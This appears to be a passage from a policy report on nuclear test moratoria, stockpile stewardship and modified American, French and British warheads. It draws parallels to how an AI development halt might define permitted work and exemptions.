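The laser's contribution to weapons data was in doubt from the start. In 2001, Rowberg reported that the other two weapons laboratories were unconvinced. Los Alamos thought the facility would be of limited use unless it achieved ignition and could work with plutonium, and plutonium experiments were not then planned. Sandia objected that the facility could not be used to certify that weapons would survive radiation from other nuclear explosions.

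An experiment on 1 October 2025 partly answered both laboratories. Scientists exposed small plutonium samples to neutrons from an igniting capsule that released 3.6 megajoules. Some of the plutonium came from an old pit, and some from a new one made for the W87-1, a warhead the United States is developing. Brunton (2026), the facility's director, says in the presentation *National Ignition Facility Update* that the laser's fusion yield has now supported certification of the W87-1's ability to survive attack. This is good evidence that the laser can supply data for a weapons programme, but the experiment tested metal samples rather than a complete warhead, and the public has only the laboratory's account of how much the data mattered.

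The laser also contributed before it achieved ignition. Reis and colleagues credit fusion experiments with more precise measurements of how hot, dense matter behaves. Scientists have built many of these measurements into their simulations.

However, ignition was not needed to maintain the old warheads. A panel that advised Congress in 2001 said a half-power laser without ignition was "not worth the investment for stockpile stewardship", as quoted by Rowberg. Yet the government kept certifying the stockpile year after year without ignition. Either the panel overestimated ignition's importance, or the laboratories were certifying warheads with less knowledge than they wanted.

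### Keeping designers and impressing rivals

Zerriffi, a critic, and Reis, who helped plan the National Ignition Facility, both describe it as a way to keep weapon scientists. Fusion gives them a difficult problem that uses many of the same skills as weapon design. They can also publish much of the work, which lets them build a reputation outside the secret laboratories. Ray Kidder, a retired Livermore weapons physicist, made a similar point about fusion experiments that use chemical explosives. He told Jones and von Hippel that the experiments were "a really good way to keep your troops up to speed", but he also thought the experiments would violate the intent of the treaty.

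There is less evidence on how well the facility has built weapons expertise. Studies of matter at very high energies helped a younger scientist explain the missing energy in old weapons tests, so the field has produced at least one person with the skills stewardship needs. But the prizes and well-attended conferences that the laboratory often mentions show only that the facility attracts physicists. To measure its effect on weapons expertise, an outsider would need to know how many of those physicists moved on to warhead work and whether they would have come to the laboratory without the laser.

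The planners also hoped that the large new facilities would strengthen deterrence by demonstrating American competence to other countries. This effect is hard to observe, and the laser's history gives some reason to doubt it. In 2016, four years after the missed deadline, Reis and colleagues wrote that the American deterrent was "none the weaker" than when testing stopped. If they were right, a very public failure had done deterrence no obvious harm, so it is hard to credit the later success with strengthening it much.

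### Stars and power stations

The laser's value to civil science is clearer. Researchers from universities including Stanford, MIT and Imperial College London have projects there in 2026 on white dwarf stars, matter falling into black holes, and the origin of heavy elements. These experiments need conditions that few other machines can create.

Progress towards fusion power is more modest. Ignition showed that a laboratory can get more energy out of a capsule than the laser puts in, which had been a major uncertainty. But the facility can't fire often enough to work as a power station. It averaged 337 shots a year between 2020 and 2024, fewer than one a day, and most were not ignition experiments. Rowberg also thought that power plants were unlikely to use its type of laser, and that the facility's cost would be hard to justify by civil research alone.

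### Whether the science makes the world safer

The physicists Prager and Córdova Carrizales (2026) argue in *Does nuclear stockpile stewardship’s science diminish global security?* that stewardship as a whole contributes to an arms race. They write that the programme gives the United States more knowledge of nuclear explosions than testing did, and so violates the spirit of a treaty meant to limit such knowledge. They point out that official policy has become more open to new designs since 2018. They think the extra assurance is worth little, because an enemy would never doubt that thousands of American warheads worked. They ask colleagues at the laser to consider the overall effect of their work, and they cite Hans Bethe, a leader of the wartime bomb project, who urged all scientists in 1995 to stop developing nuclear weapons.

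Satellite images show that China is building a fusion laser in Sichuan province with an experimental bay about 50% larger than the American one. The images have been cited as evidence that rivals respond to the American program. China may well be copying the United States, but it is also interested in fusion energy, and it has its own reason to want laboratory data because its archive of nuclear test data is small.

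The Department of Energy's 1995 study *The National Ignition Facility (NIF) and the issue of nonproliferation* concluded that the risk of spreading weapons knowledge was manageable, although the department was judging its own project. In 2013, a more independent National Research Council panel distinguished information about physics from information about weapon design, and found that no fusion facility could replace test experience for a country that had never exploded a thermonuclear weapon. This finding is stronger evidence against the fear that laser fusion will help new countries build advanced weapons than against the fear that it will help existing nuclear powers improve theirs, because those powers already have test experience.

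Much of the disagreement is about what would have happened without stewardship. Prager and Córdova Carrizales consider a return to testing worse than the present arrangement, but think having neither testing nor stewardship would be safest. That option may never have been available, since Clinton made American support for the test ban conditional on stewardship. There were also alternatives to this laser that did not require new tests. Zerriffi argued that a smaller programme of maintenance and refurbishment would have been enough. The old warheads were certified many times before the laser achieved ignition, which supports his argument as far as those warheads are concerned. The case for the laser is stronger if the United States also wants to build new ones.

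### Judging work by its stated purpose

Since the laser serves all these purposes, its owners can emphasise whichever one suits the audience. The same type of shot can help certify a warhead, train a physicist and test a theory about stars. In the 1990s the government justified the laser as a way to maintain existing weapons without tests, but it now presents the laser's upgrade as support for "stockpile modernization", according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *NNSA and LLNL Advance Laser Upgrade for Nuclear Stockpile Mission*. A rule that permitted the laser only for maintenance would have required inspectors to decide where maintenance ended.

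The 1975 exemption avoids this problem because it describes the experiment rather than its intention. Inspectors could check the size of a pellet and the presence of a laser. But the exemption doesn't limit energy, so the United States can plan to go from 3 megajoules to more than 200 without consulting anyone on whether the exemption still makes sense.

An AI halt could combine a physical description of permitted work with such a limit. For example, developers might be free to run evaluations up to a stated amount of computation but need fresh approval to exceed it, whether or not they called the work safety research. For fusion, Burroughs also suggests separating civil research from the weapons programme. Governments could likewise keep permitted AI research out of defence ministries, although armed forces could still use whatever the researchers published.

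## American warheads changed without tests

The United States has altered or planned several weapons since its last nuclear test. Scientists exposed the new plutonium for one of them, the W87-1, to neutrons in the Livermore laser. In American weapon names, B stands for a bomb dropped by aircraft and W for a warhead carried by a missile. The number after the hyphen marks a modification, so the B61-12 is a later version of the B61, a bomb from the 1960s.

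| Weapon | Status | Nuclear explosive package | Main military effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| B61-11 | In service since 1997 | Reused in a hardened case | Can penetrate the ground to attack bunkers |
| W76-1 | First delivered in 2009 | Refurbished | New fuze makes it far more effective against missile silos |
| W76-2 | Deployed by early 2020 | Altered to give a low yield | Allows a small nuclear strike from a submarine |
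| B61-12 | First built in 2021 | Refurbished | Guided tail gives high accuracy at a lower yield |
| B61-13 | First built in 2025 | Reused from an older, more powerful B61 | Same tail with a higher yield, for harder or larger targets |
| Reliable Replacement Warhead | Cancelled | New, but close to tested designs | None |
| W87-1 | In development | Newly made, based on the tested W87 | Mainly greater safety |
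| W93 | In development | To be based on tested designs | Not yet clear |

None of the five weapons the United States has built contains a new type of nuclear explosive package. Péczeli and Goodwin report a definition of a new design that Paul Brown of Livermore and Thomas Scheber of Los Alamos proposed during the treaty debate of the 1990s. A warhead would count as new if it had never been in the stockpile and had an untested package, but not if it was refurbished or remanufactured. Brown and Scheber admitted that many possible weapons lay between these two cases. The five weapons are not new by this definition, but each can do something its predecessor could not.

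### Why accuracy matters more than yield

An explosion destroys a hardened target, such as a missile silo, only if it is close enough. The radius within which it succeeds grows with the cube root of the yield, so doubling the radius takes eight times the yield. Planners measure accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the aim point in which half the warheads land. The chance of success depends on how the area the blast can destroy compares with the area over which the warheads scatter. Since areas grow with the square of a radius, the standard measure of lethality against hardened targets is:

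lethality = yield^(2/3) ÷ CEP²

Halving the miss distance multiplies lethality by four. Lethality scales with yield to the two-thirds power, so doubling the yield multiplies it by only about 1.6, and a fourfold gain requires eight times the yield.

Missiles already in service differ in accuracy. Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol (2017), in *How US nuclear force modernization is undermining strategic stability*, give a miss distance of about 100 metres for the submarine-launched Trident II and about 160 metres for the land-based Minuteman III. The same warhead would therefore be about 2.6 times as lethal on the Trident.

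The test ban does not stop engineers from improving accuracy, because they can still test guidance systems, sensors and fuzes on real missiles. Accuracy is less useful against cities, large bases or missile launchers hidden in forests, where the attacker needs to cover an area. Further improvements also add little once a warhead is almost certain to destroy its target.

### A new fuze for an old warhead

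The W76 is the most numerous warhead in the American arsenal. It has a yield of 100 kilotons and sits on Trident missiles. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) refurbished it to last until 2040 or later, replacing the arming, fuzing and firing system, which controls when the warhead explodes. The refurbished warhead is called the W76-1.

The old fuze set off the warhead at a fixed height. Kristensen and his co-authors, who have long studied nuclear forces from outside government, explain why this wasted many shots. An explosion will destroy the target if it occurs within a dome-shaped region above the target. With the old fuze, a warhead flying slightly too far could pass through the upper part of this dome and explode beyond it. The new fuze measures the warhead's altitude before it re-enters the atmosphere, calculates how far off course it is, and adjusts the height of the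 explosion so that it occurs inside the dome. Planners can also aim slightly beyond the target, so that the fuze can correct many shots that would otherwise have fallen short.

According to *How to Increase Nuclear Crisis Stability*, the fuze reduces the error along the flight path to about the size of the sideways error. It cannot correct a miss to the left or right because it does not steer the warhead.

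Kristensen and his co-authors calculated the chance of destroying two kinds of target. The last column of the table follows from their single-warhead figures if each shot is independent.

| Target | One warhead, old fuze | One warhead, new fuze | Three warheads, old fuze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest Russian silos (10,000 pounds per square inch) | about 50% | 86% | 88% |
| Most other hardened targets (2,000 pounds per square inch) | 83% | 99% | over 99% |

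Their claim that the fuze roughly tripled the force's killing power comes from comparing the last two columns, where one warhead with the new fuze does about as much as three with the old one.

To match the fuze's effect without it, the Navy would have had to reduce the miss distance from 100 metres to about 60, or raise the yield from 100 kilotons to nearly 480, slightly more than that of its larger warhead, the W88. These figures rest on the usual assumption about how shots scatter, which makes a target's chance of surviving one warhead one half raised to the power (lethal radius ÷ CEP)². The two distances are roughly equal for a W76 and a very hard silo, so about half the targets survive. Cutting that to 14% requires lethality to rise by a factor of about 2.8.

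Russia had 136 missile silos in 2017. Kristensen and his co-authors considered an attack with two W76-1 warheads aimed at each silo, which would use 272 of the 506 then deployed on submarines. If every missile worked, about three silos would survive with the new fuze, compared with 34 with the old one.

They also wrote that a decade earlier only about 20% of American submarine warheads could destroy hardened targets, and that all of them now could. This contrast depends on how hard a target must be to count as hardened. By the same article's figures, the old W76 already had an 83% chance against targets of the lower hardness, which included almost all of Russia's hardened targets. The fuze made the greatest difference against the strongest silos, where it raised a single warhead's chance of success by a factor of about 1.7. Fetter, Garwin and von Hippel (2018), in *Nuclear weapons dangers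 and policy options*, overstate the change by describing it as a tripling of the kill probability.

### Whether the fuze added a military capability

NNSA has said that the refurbished W76 "does not provide new military capabilities", which the Obama administration promised in 2010 not to add to nuclear weapons. The Air Force, which is installing some of the same technology on land-based missiles, told Congress that its new fuze was functionally equivalent to the old one.

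Other official statements contradict this. In 1997 Rear Admiral George Nanos, who ran the Navy's missile programme, wrote that the old fuze could threaten only "urban industrial targets", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Small Fuze*. He expected a new fuze to let the W76 meet the Trident's original requirement for attacking hardened targets. The Energy Department's stockpile plan that year gave the same purpose. Almost two decades later, the Pentagon credited the new fuze in budget documents with "an efficient hard target kill capability", according to Physics Today's *Did a warhead's refurbishment enhance its military capabilities?* (2017).

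The Navy also had a clear motive to improve the fuze. The START II treaty, signed in 1993, would have required the United States to retire the MX, its best land-based missile for attacking silos, and the Navy had only about 400 W88 warheads. A 1994 government study found that a better fuze would let submarines cover Russian targets with fewer warheads. The evidence that the weapon as a whole gained a new capability is strong, so NNSA's denial is defensible only if "capability" refers to the nuclear explosive package, whose yield did not increase.

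The size of the improvement is less certain. In 2021 the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom, reported that the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press thought the new fuzes had roughly doubled the submarine fleet's destructive power. Paul Hommert, who directed Sandia while it developed the technology, called the improvement "underappreciated". The exact figure depends on the missile's accuracy, which is secret, and on how much blast Russian silos can actually withstand.

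Experts disagree more about the consequences. Kristensen and his co-authors feared that Russia would keep its missiles ready to launch at the first sign of attack, or let lower-ranking officers order a launch. They put Russia's warning time at 15 minutes or less. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, agreed that such improvements gave Russia and China a reason to use nuclear weapons early in a crisis, and thought the modest extra ability to destroy deeply buried command posts was not worth that risk. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) concluded instead that the United States should improve its ability to destroy enemy nuclear forces and not reduce its arsenal.

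John Harvey, a former Pentagon official, accepted that fear of a pre-emptive attack already existed but thought it hard to know whether better warheads would make a mistaken launch more likely. His caution seems right, because Kristensen and his co-authors themselves wrote that Russian officers would already have expected American land-based missiles to destroy their silos. The fuze changed how many American warheads such an attack would need and how many would be left for other targets.

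Fewer warheads per target could also allow a smaller arsenal. Jon Wolfsthal, who advised Vice President Biden on nuclear policy, said that better accuracy helped persuade military leaders that the country could manage with a third fewer deployed warheads. President Obama announced that conclusion in 2013 but did not carry out the reduction, partly because he wanted Russia to reduce its forces too. A smaller, more accurate force would not necessarily be less dangerous to Russian silos. Arms control agreements that count warheads do not limit this kind of improvement, and neither does a test ban.

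The basic idea of the fuze did not require the laboratories' large lasers and supercomputers. The Navy had ordered a similar one for the W88 in the early 1980s, and engineers planned five missile flights to develop the version for the W76. A better scaffold could similarly improve an existing AI model during a halt.

### Bombs and warheads for particular targets

The other weapons in service also gained new uses when engineers changed their yield or the parts around the nuclear package. For the B61-11, engineers put the nuclear package from an earlier B61 into a stronger case that can survive hitting the ground. An explosion a few metres underground passes far more energy into the earth than one on the surface, so a smaller bomb can threaten the same bunker. The B61-11 replaced a bomb with a yield of nine megatons. It entered service about a year after the United States signed the test ban,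 and officials described it as a modification.

The B61-12 has a guided tail. The Center for Public Integrity reports that it is considerably more accurate than its predecessors and has a lower yield, which reduces fallout and damage around the target. Under the lethality measure, a bomb whose miss distance falls to a third could have one twenty-seventh of the yield and be as effective against a hardened target. Lieber and Press argue more generally that highly accurate delivery permits nuclear strikes with almost no fallout.

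This could make a president more willing to use the bomb. Kristensen complained that designers now accepted greater usability as a reasonable aim. Don Cook, who had helped oversee weapons production under Obama, replied that an enemy would take a more usable weapon more seriously, so nobody would need to use it. Neither prediction has much direct evidence, because no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945.

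In 2023 the Pentagon announced the B61-13, which combines the guided tail with a yield similar to the B61-7's, one of the more powerful older versions. The Pentagon justified it as a weapon for military targets that were harder or covered a larger area. Better accuracy had made lower yields practical, but planners still wanted a high yield for these targets, and with a tested package they could have both.

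The W76-2 is the only deployed weapon in this group for which engineers deliberately changed what the nuclear explosive package does. According to War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, an official policy statement, argued that a president needed a proportionate response if an enemy used a few nuclear weapons in a regional war. Fetter and colleagues pointed out that such a response did not require a new warhead. Engineers could turn an existing two-stage warhead into a low-yield one by removing the secondary, so that only the primary exploded.

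The test archive already contained relevant data on primaries, but the military effect was new. American submarines could now deliver a small nuclear explosion quickly over a long distance. An enemy watching on radar would see the same type of missile whether it carried one small warhead or several large ones, and might respond as if it carried the large ones.

Prager and Córdova Carrizales note that the 2018 review also criticised a "rigid continuing policy" against new capabilities. *Strengthening Deterrence and Reducing Nuclear Risks* (Ford, 2020), a State Department defence of the W76-2, introduced the warhead under the heading "U.S. Nuclear Innovation for Deterrence".

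### What "reliability" and "safety" can cover

Officials have usually justified changes to warheads as improvements in reliability or safety. These reasons are often genuine, but the changes can also bring a military gain. For example, Sandia wanted the new fuzes to withstand electronic jamming and radiation from nearby nuclear explosions. Michael Elliott, a former deputy director for strategic stability at the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Center for Public Integrity that greater reliability makes a weapon more effective and more likely to succeed.

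Most reliability problems also lie outside the nuclear explosive package. Prager and Córdova Carrizales cite a National Academy of Sciences finding that the reliability of existing weapons depends entirely on the non-nuclear parts, including the missile or aircraft that delivers them. A programme that aims only to make warheads more dependable will therefore do much of its work on components that also determine accuracy.

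New parts can also cause new problems. The government wanted to save about $170 million by using one family of fuzes on several weapons. A $5 capacitor performed poorly in tests, and engineers had to replace it in hundreds of units. The Center for Public Integrity estimates that this caused a year's delay and added about $750 million in costs. Because the part was electronic, engineers could find the fault by ordinary testing before the weapons entered service.

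In 1992, supporters of testing argued that making older warheads safer by fitting them with less sensitive chemical explosives would require nuclear tests. By 2018, the laboratories were confident enough in their simulations to propose replacing the primaries in some missile warheads with ones that used the safer explosive and had passed earlier tests. According to Fetter and colleagues, some analysts worried about combining components that had never exploded together. The Navy thought the change was unnecessary because it had never had an accident that scattered plutonium.

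The W87-1 is the clearest result of this approach. It will replace the W78 on land-based missiles and use the safer explosive, which the W78 lacks. NNSA expects to build the first one in the early 2030s. On that schedule, the improvement that senators discussed in 1992 will reach these missiles about forty years later, without a nuclear test. The delay is due partly to the moratorium and partly to cost and changing military plans.

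### How long plutonium cores last

Ageing gave the government another reason to change its warheads. Before the moratorium, the laboratories had little need to know how plutonium aged, because factories regularly replaced old weapons. In 1989 the government stopped work at Rocky Flats, the Colorado plant that made pits. Martz (2014), a plutonium specialist at Los Alamos, recalls in the lecture *Without Testing* that scientists did not know whether age would affect the metal's strength or how easily it compressed.

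In 1997 Martz started a programme at Los Alamos to study ageing in all the materials of a warhead. Its budget grew fivefold from $7 million within a few years. By 1999 there were 40 research projects at Los Alamos and another 100 elsewhere.

JASON reviewed the laboratories' 2006 estimate that most pits would last at least 85 years, and was somewhat more optimistic. It found that, considering plutonium ageing alone, most types of primary would last more than 100 years, and that the laboratories had ways to deal with the others. In 2012 Livermore reported no unexpected changes in plutonium artificially aged to the equivalent of 150 years.

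Many American pits date from the 1980s, so a life of 100 years would take them into the 2080s. These findings weakened the case for replacing warheads quickly but did not settle it, because accelerated ageing may not reproduce everything that happens over a century, and a warhead may fail even if its pit is sound. In 2019 JASON urged the government to study ageing further and to restore pit production as soon as possible, in case problems appeared. A country that waited for clear evidence of decay might then need many years to build a pit factory.

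Restoring pit production also gives designers more freedom. If the laboratories can use only old pits, they must design any new warhead around one of them. The W87-1 will have newly made pits, and the same factories could later make pits for the W93 or another design. A country may therefore need the same factories to guard against ageing pits and to prepare for new warheads.

### The replacement warhead that Congress stopped

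The Reliable Replacement Warhead came closest to a new design in the first two decades after the last test. The Bush administration began the programme in the mid-2000s because it wanted warheads with larger margins that would be less sensitive to ageing and small manufacturing errors, and easier to protect from accidents and theft. The Energy and Defense Departments said the designs would draw firmly on past nuclear tests and not require new ones.

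Livermore and Los Alamos produced competing designs. In March 2007 the government chose Livermore's, mainly because officials were more confident that the laboratories could certify it without a test. The Los Alamos design had more novel features. This is one of the few public cases in which the lack of testing clearly counted against a particular design.

Congress stopped the programme soon afterwards by refusing to fund it for the 2008 fiscal year, because many members wanted a new nuclear strategy before they paid for a new warhead. The favourable findings on plutonium had also made replacement seem less urgent. JASON reviewed Livermore's plans in 2007 and warned that certification was not yet assured, which also gave opponents a technical argument. The Obama administration ended the programme in 2009.

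Péczeli and Goodwin treat the programme as evidence that the laboratories could certify new designs close to those they had tested. The programme shows that the laboratories were confident they could do this, but they never had to complete the certification. The W93, a submarine warhead planned for the 2030s, may better test that confidence. The Pentagon has said that the W93 will rely on previously tested nuclear designs and will not need a nuclear test explosion. Péczeli and Goodwin report that NNSA has had its staff practise by designing and building prototypes for imagined future threats, because it feared they were not fully using their skills.

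### What the lack of tests prevented

The moratorium's most important effect is that the United States has not fielded an untested type of nuclear explosive package since 1992. In 1997 Bruce Tarter, then director of Livermore, told the Senate that an entirely new warhead developed without nuclear tests was unlikely to meet the standards for certification. He thought some modifications of tested designs might be acceptable.

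People sometimes credit the test ban with the effects of other restraints. The Bush administration wanted a new bomb that could penetrate deeper into rock than the B61-11. The leading proposal used an existing nuclear package, so the lack of tests was not the main obstacle. Congress refused to fund the bomb for 2005, and the administration gave up on it the following year.

From 1993 to 2003, Congress also prohibited research, even on paper, that could lead to a new warhead of less than five kilotons. After Congress repealed the ban, the government did not build a new low-yield nuclear package. When it wanted a low-yield submarine warhead in 2018, it altered the W76, which was cheaper, faster and easier to certify than the alternatives.

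Some exotic weapons had lost support before testing ended. During the 1980s Livermore tried to use a nuclear explosion to power an X-ray laser that could shoot down missiles. The project depended on repeated tests and produced disputed results, and by 1992 it had lost most of its funding and political backing. The testing moratorium has since made any serious attempt to revive it much harder.

The designs that the ban prevented are hard to count because most would have disappeared long before Congress could vote on them. A designer who knows that the laboratory directors will not certify an unfamiliar package has little reason to propose one. The Los Alamos replacement warhead is unusual because it reached a public competition, where officials explained why they preferred its more conservative rival.

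## French and British warheads after the last tests

French designers also turned to a more conservative kind of warhead when they expected testing to end, but they tested the idea first. Between September 1995 and January 1996, France set off six nuclear explosions in the Pacific. It later put two new warheads into service without testing either. Britain, which lost its test site when the American moratorium began, is developing a new warhead with American help.

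### Why France started testing again

The military division of CEA, the French atomic energy commission, designs the country's warheads. In 1989 its staff began discussing how laboratory experiments could replace nuclear tests, and in 1991 they started a programme to prepare for a limit on testing. President Mitterrand suspended tests in April 1992, before the staff were ready. An official history, CEA (2025), says he imposed the moratorium on the laboratory and the armed forces without real consultation.

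Roger Baléras, the head of the division, argued that France needed further tests before it could rely on simulation. In July 1993 Mitterrand appointed a commission under the chief of the defence staff. The commission agreed with Baléras, but Mitterrand kept the moratorium. His successor, Jacques Chirac, had said during the 1995 election campaign that he had yet to meet a competent scientist who thought simulation could replace testing, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *France's Finger on Button To Resume Nuclear Testing*. On 13 June 1995, a few weeks after his election, Chirac announced that France would conduct a final series of up to eight tests, finish by the end of May 1996 and then sign the test ban.

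### What the explosions were for

Senator Jean Faure set out the official reasons in a budget report that November. According to Faure (1995), in *Défense nucléaire, espace et services communs*, the tests had three purposes:

- to complete the certification of the TN 75, a warhead for new missile submarines;
- to prove more "robust" designs, which would still work if materials aged or factories made parts slightly differently;
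- to collect measurements against which scientists could check their simulations.

According to the official history, one test was for the TN 75 and five were for the move to simulation. Designers had worked on the TN 75 since 1985 and had optimised it heavily, especially to make it hard to detect on radar and able to survive enemy defences. The robust designs, by contrast, gave up some performance and sophistication for wider margins, as Faure pointed out.

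France particularly needed tolerant designs because it replaces its warheads after about twenty years, and each new generation would differ a little from anything it had tested. CEA's *Les 20 ans du programme Simulation* (2016) acknowledges that the designers also knew their models of some physical processes were inadequate. A wide margin would protect against errors they could not yet calculate.

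Faure insisted that France was not designing new types of weapon, which was true in the sense that it was not seeking a higher yield or a new military use. But the robust charge was a new approach to the nuclear package, and Baléras had wanted tests because calculation alone could not validate it. The test series therefore helped France build future warheads as well as maintain existing ones.

Buying the knowledge from the United States was an unattractive alternative. Faure wrote that France and the United States used different technologies, and that relying on American simulation would compromise the independence of the French force.

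### The cost in protest

The first explosion, in September 1995, set off riots in Tahiti. About 3,000 young people burned and looted the airport and shops in Papeete, the capital of French Polynesia, The Independent reported. New Zealand and Chile recalled their ambassadors, and Nauru suspended diplomatic relations. According to *A Fancy Price for France's Pride*, an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, sales of French wine plunged in Australia and New Zealand, and in Australia protesters vandalised French restaurants and Air France jets could not get fuel.

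Faure attributed much of the protest to commercial rivalry and a wish to drive France out of the Pacific. He conceded that France would have avoided its awkward position if it had prepared properly for the 1992 moratorium. A French defence of the decision in The Independent similarly said that the suspension had come "a little too early" to collect the data for simulation.

Chirac ended the series on 29 January 1996, after six tests. He had said beforehand that he would stop early if he had enough information, regardless of what others thought. His defence minister called all six tests "particularly successful scientifically", according to the Los Angeles Times article *France Ends Nuclear Tests, to Press for Ban* (1996). The protests gave Chirac another reason to finish quickly, and the public record does not show whether they mattered more than having enough information.

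Strategic analysts quoted in The Moscow Times' *Nuclear Test Costs Dwarfed Benefits* thought the political damage from France's last tests almost certainly outweighed the military gain. They said this before France had used the results to build anything. The two warheads it built later make the gain look larger, although France might have kept a nuclear force without the tests by rebuilding its older designs.

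### Closing the Pacific site

France finished dismantling its Pacific test centre in August 1998. CEA's *30 years for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2026) says no other nuclear-weapon state has decommissioned all its test facilities. France also stopped producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. At France's request, the International Atomic Energy Agency studied the two test atolls and concluded in 1998 that the remaining radioactive material would cause no detectable health effects. This conclusion covered present and future doses, not those islanders had received from 46 earlier atmospheric explosions.

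France no longer has a test site, so it would find it much harder to return to testing than the United States would. It also has no old test tunnels whose use other governments might question, as they do with those at Lop Nur. But it still experiments with plutonium at a laboratory in Burgundy, and says that these experiments release no nuclear energy.

### Seven billion euros of simulation

The French simulation programme officially began in 1996. By 2016 it had cost about €7 billion, an average of €350 million a year. This was roughly a tenth of the planned American stewardship budget, which paid for a wider range of work. The French defence ministry estimated that simulation had reduced the cost of guaranteeing warheads by 60% compared with the testing era.

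| Facility | What it does | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| AIRIX | Takes X-ray images of heavy metal as explosives compress it | First trial in 1999, stopped in 2012 |
| Epure | Continues this work with the AIRIX machine and later additions | From 2014 |
| LIL | Prototype laser for weapons physics | 2002 to 2014 |
| Laser Mégajoule | Studies matter in conditions like those of a nuclear explosion | From 2014, first fusion experiment in 2019 |
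| TERA computers | Simulate the whole weapon | 5 teraflops in 2001, 25 petaflops by 2017 |
| EXA1 computer | Replaced TERA | Installed 2021 to 2024, over 100 petaflops |

In its 2016 brochure, CEA claims that the programme was a perfect success in timing, performance and cost. The laser's history does not support the claim about timing. In 1995 Faure expected it to have 240 beams, cost about six billion francs (roughly €0.9 billion) and start operating in 2003. It opened eleven years late. By then the design had been cut to 176 beams, and technicians were still adding them years later.

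### Two warheads without tests of their own

The first of the new warheads, the TNA, arms a missile carried by aircraft. France decided in 2007 to produce it and certified it in 2009. The second, the TNO, is for submarine missiles. France certified it in 2015 and put it into service the next year, and the armed forces had received all the TNO warheads by mid-2018, according to testimony at the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament.

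The official history calls the TNA the first nuclear weapon in the world guaranteed by simulation. That is fair only if "guaranteed by simulation" includes using data from old tests. An account published by the French association Sauvons le Climat describes the method in three parts. Designers started from the robust charge they had tested in the final series. They used simulation to check the changes they made to turn this charge into a usable weapon, and changes that might appear as it aged. They also trained and certified a new generation of designers who had never conducted a nuclear test.

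The laboratory assembled what it calls a "standard of guarantee" for the calculations, a chain of programs with fixed input data and rules for their use. It twice replaced this standard with a more accurate one between 1996 and 2016. CEA calls the old test results irreplaceable because nothing else could check the whole chain at once.

The dates show how much the tested charge contributed. France certified the TNA five years before the Laser Mégajoule opened, so the full laser cannot have been essential to that warhead. It certified the TNO only a year after the opening. The prototype laser provided weapons data during those years, though many of its roughly forty series of experiments were for civil science or to prepare for the larger machine. As in the United States, the most expensive experimental facility opened too late for the first warheads it was supposed to support.

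CEA considers people the hardest part of the problem. In the past, a designer had to succeed in several tests before guaranteeing a weapon. Trainees now compare their predictions with laboratory experiments that each resemble one phase of an explosion. The head of the military division vouches for the warheads to the president, and according to the official history, no one else is in a position to do so. France has no second design laboratory to challenge his judgment, whereas in the United States Livermore can challenge Los Alamos. Outside scientists can use the lasers and some of the computers, so they can criticize the basic physics but not the secret designs.

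French policy has also become more ambitious. The government's 2008 White Paper on defence said the simulation programme was only for adapting nuclear weapon systems to ageing, new technology and changes in defences, not for developing new ones. Since 2024 the programme has also covered a warhead's stealth, accuracy and re-entry into the atmosphere. The official history says this will help designers optimise future weapons against better defences. A government can call that adaptation, but it also makes a nuclear force more effective.

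### Britain's borrowed archive

Britain held more than half its tests jointly with the United States. A 1958 agreement allows the two countries to exchange information about weapon design, and British scientists took part in subcritical experiments in Nevada in 2002 and 2006. Britain can therefore draw on American experience that it would have needed hundreds of tests to acquire on its own, although the extent of its access to the American archive is not public.

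In 2010 Britain also signed a treaty with France to share Epure, the X-ray facility in Burgundy, and a centre at Aldermaston in England that develops equipment for it. The two countries save money by splitting the costs of building, running and eventually dismantling the facility. Their scientists exchange measurement techniques, but each country conducts its own experiments and keeps the results to itself.

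Britain announced in February 2020 that it would replace its present warhead. The replacement, called Astraea or A21/Mk7, will be the first warhead Britain has designed since its last test. Engineers at Aldermaston are developing it in parallel with the American W93, and both warheads will use the same American-designed shell for protection during re-entry. The British government calls its programme sovereign, yet in 2020 Defence Secretary Ben Wallace wrote to members of Congress asking them to fund the W93. In the Strategic Defence Review of June 2025, the government promised £15 billion for the warhead programme during the current parliament. Astraea is still in development, so Britain has not yet shown that it can certify a new design without testing it.

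### Collecting data before the door closes

France is the clearest case of a state that gathered data because it expected a ban, but it was not the only one. China kept testing during the treaty negotiations, though Faure thought that its tests, unlike the French ones, were for new types of weapon. On 13 May 1998, India's government announced that it had conducted two small explosions that day to improve its computer simulations and prepare for possible subcritical experiments. The United States is a partial exception because Clinton gave up the 15 tests that Congress had allowed, but the country already had by far the largest archive of test data.

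Developers who expected an AI halt would have a similar reason to start their largest training runs early and save the models and measurements for later study. A government could prevent this by imposing the halt without warning, but the French moratorium of 1992 shows the risk. Officials who felt it had caught them unprepared spent three years arguing for an exception and then got one.

### Who gains most from permitted work

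In 1995 French officials defended their tests by pointing out that some countries had more data from past tests than others. Faure argued that the United States and Russia could stop more easily because they had much more data. The later record supports him in part. Britain and China have each conducted 45 tests, but Britain can consult the United States, which has conducted 1,030, while China has no comparable partner. Chinese designers can buy faster computers and build larger lasers, but they have fewer past explosions to check the results against.

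The number of past tests is a poor guide on its own to whether a country can field new warheads without testing. France conducted about a fifth as many tests as the United States, yet it has fielded two newly designed warheads since testing ended, while the United States has mainly refurbished or altered old ones. The final French series added only 3% to the country's total, but it was valuable because its experiments matched the warheads France intended to build. Politics also mattered, since Congress stopped the American replacement warhead before the laboratories could finish it.

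The disadvantage is much clearer for India and Pakistan, which have conducted three and two tests respectively. India says it exploded a two-stage device in 1998, but K. Santhanam, a defence scientist who had helped run the tests, said in 2009 that its yield had fallen well short of the official figure. Other Indian officials rejected his claim. If he was right, designers who adjusted their simulations to match the official figure would carry the error into every later design. Pakistan has never claimed to have tested a two-stage weapon, so it has no test of its own to check a simulation against. Both countries can still build more of the bombs they have tested and put them on better missiles.

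## What AI halts permit and whom they exempt

The test ban prohibits nuclear explosions and leaves almost everything else to the signatories' interpretation. An AI halt would need more detailed rules, because no single event marks when training becomes dangerous. Someone would have to choose a limit, list the exceptions and decide who may inspect a military data centre.

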